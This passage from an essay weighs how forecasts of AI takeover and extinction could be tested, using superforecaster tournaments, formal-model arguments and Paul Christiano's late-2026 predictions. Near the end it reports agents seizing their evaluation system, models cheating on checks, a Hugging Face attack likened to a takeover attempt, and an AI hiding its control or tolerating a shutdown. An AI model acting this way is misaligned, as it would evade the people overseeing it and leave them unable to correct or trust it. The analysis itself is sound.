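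Sceptics can make their claims even harder to refute than Dora's. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews Prakash Narayanan, who puts the probability at "literally zero". Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year, but he thinks the market will stop any single AI from taking control of the future, because many players are competing and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That may be a decent argument for a low probability, but zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so he would have to ignore all evidence of doom, however strong.

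### Models that are too simple or too complex

A mathematical model might settle a claim that we can't test in time. Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson considered this possibility in *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024). Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper formulates an extreme version, in which virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The researchers examined what a formal model would need to contain before we could use it to judge whether the arguments for this hypothesis work, but they took no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

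Some people argue that an AI with almost any goal would use up resources that people need to live. A simulated robot that pushes boxes around a room can't test this, because the room doesn't contain people or anything they need. The setup guarantees that the robot won't harm anyone. To test the argument, a model must include everything the argument relies on, such as people who depend on their surroundings and an AI that can act in ways its designers didn't foresee.

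Each of these requirements makes the model more complicated, so any model detailed enough to be informative about extinction may be too complex to analyse. In that case, current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk is real.

Such a model may still be possible. Kovařík and his co-authors wrote only that evaluating the hypothesis formally might be exceedingly difficult, and someone may find a way to simplify the problem. Their argument is also about formal models, so it doesn't rule out experiments on real AI systems, which can test parts of the second and third premises. But if they are right, the lack of a rigorous model that predicts extinction gives sceptics little support, because such a model would be hard to find even if the prediction were true. People who worry about extinction can't claim scientific support from models either.

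### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-run questions from its 2022 tournament and found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much long-run risk they saw. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

So neither side can say that the best forecasters agree with it. The test was fairly weak, because so few of the settled questions were about AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen probably has little to do with judging an AI's aims. It could also have missed a small connection between forecasters' accuracy and which side they take. But readers who defer to superforecasters because of their general record, or to worried experts because they expected faster AI progress, are relying on a connection that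 the institute looked for and didn't find.

In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to look for shared tests. Half were AI experts who were worried about the risk, and the other half were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. The worried group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. Over eight weeks they discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

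Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

The gap is hard to close, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 60% chance of such a finding by 2030 if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The finding would then be good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

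| | Worried group | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points |
| If the finding happens | 43% | 0.36% | 42 points |
| If it doesn't | 11% | 0.06% | 11 points |

A warning would double the gap between the two groups, even though both would be responding correctly to the same news. To reach 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The answer to any single question about the next few years is unlikely to provide that, but the answers to several independent questions could. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the institute's question, because OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own jobs.

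The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such things could happen. A record of predicting AI progress is more relevant to the question of timing than to an AI's aims, but only if progress continues to the point where takeover is possible.

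### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

A few people have put dates on AI takeover. Christiano did so in public lectures in early November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) reproduce in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led AI safety at a US government agency, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

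He told the audience that his most important sentence was "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" as people do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano said that there was no quantitative model or set of similar past events to support an exact probability of AI takeover, and that someone might say 10%, 50% or 90%. He thought takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go quite that fast, but he still called the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies.

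He gave more precise figures for the coming year in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November. He put the risk of takeover at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

Dividing these figures gives a rough idea of how much of the takeover forecast depends on AI progress. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10% chance of takeover and a one-third chance of superintelligence imply about a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. The implied figure is probably higher, because the 10% estimate allows for some slowing down and the one-third estimate doesn't. Evidence about the pace of research helps us judge the one-third estimate, but the 30% or more depends on whether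 AIs would aim to take over, hide that aim and succeed, which we can't check against anyone's record of predicting benchmark results.

Christiano's record on predicting the pace of AI progress is mixed. In Patel's earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that he is happy with many of his predictions, but that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop relatively gradually and turn out safe. It counts in his favour that he changed his mind publicly. But underestimating the pace before doesn't make his new figure right, and it is very little evidence of whether he understands AI's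 aims.

#### What would count against it, and when

The last column of this table compares Christiano with a sceptic who considers the event practically impossible. It gives the likelihood ratio if the event doesn't happen, so a lower number counts more heavily against Christiano.

| Christiano's forecast | Due | What would count against it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | November 2027 | No AI is much better than people at almost everything, and nobody slowed down | 0.67 |
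| About a 10% risk of takeover within a year | November 2027 | People can still stop the leading AI systems | 0.9 |
| A "high risk" of takeover within three years | November 2029 | The same | 0.9 if "high" means 10%, 0.5 if it means 50%, 0.1 if it means 90% |

A quiet 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against his takeover forecast for that year, because he thought a quiet year was by far the most likely outcome. Three quiet years could be much stronger evidence against his three-year forecast, but only if he says what "high" means. He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer and heart disease each cause roughly a fifth or more of deaths in rich countries, so his claim suggests a lifetime risk of around 20% or higher, but it doesn't give a figure for three years.

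Other forecasts from the same month have similar gaps. Eli Lifland worried that humanity might lose control within three to twelve months. Zvi reports that an OpenAI employee responded by complaining that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others use them to mean something much milder. Kokotajlo told Patel that misaligned AIs will probably be in charge in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. "Probably" means more than 50%, so if people are still in charge at the end of 2028 and the companies have not slowed down substantially, that will count against him by a factor of at least two.

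The claim that people can still stop the leading AI systems is hard to check, because an AI in control might hide that it was. Christiano's definition suggests testing the claim by trying to stop them. A government could order the largest AI systems to shut down for a day, and engineers could confirm from separate electricity meters that they had. If the systems stayed off, that would count against a takeover having already happened. It would be weaker evidence against an AI that was waiting and willing to be shut down for a day.

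Some of Christiano's reasons can be tested sooner than his forecast. He thinks that the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that the main differences were that the AIs didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. If more capable models cause further incidents during 2027, and investigators with full access to the transcripts still find no sign of either trait, that will count against his view of where AI's aims are heading. It will also count against his view if models cheat less after developers penalize cheating, provided that they also cheat less on checks they don't know about.

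The last premise can fail even if the others hold. Zvi lists several ways Christiano's scenario could end better. An AI that seized control of its own scoring might stop there because its score was already perfect or because going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained control of the system that was evaluating them, and people stopped them. Success didn't follow in that case, but those models were much weaker than the ones Christiano is worried about.
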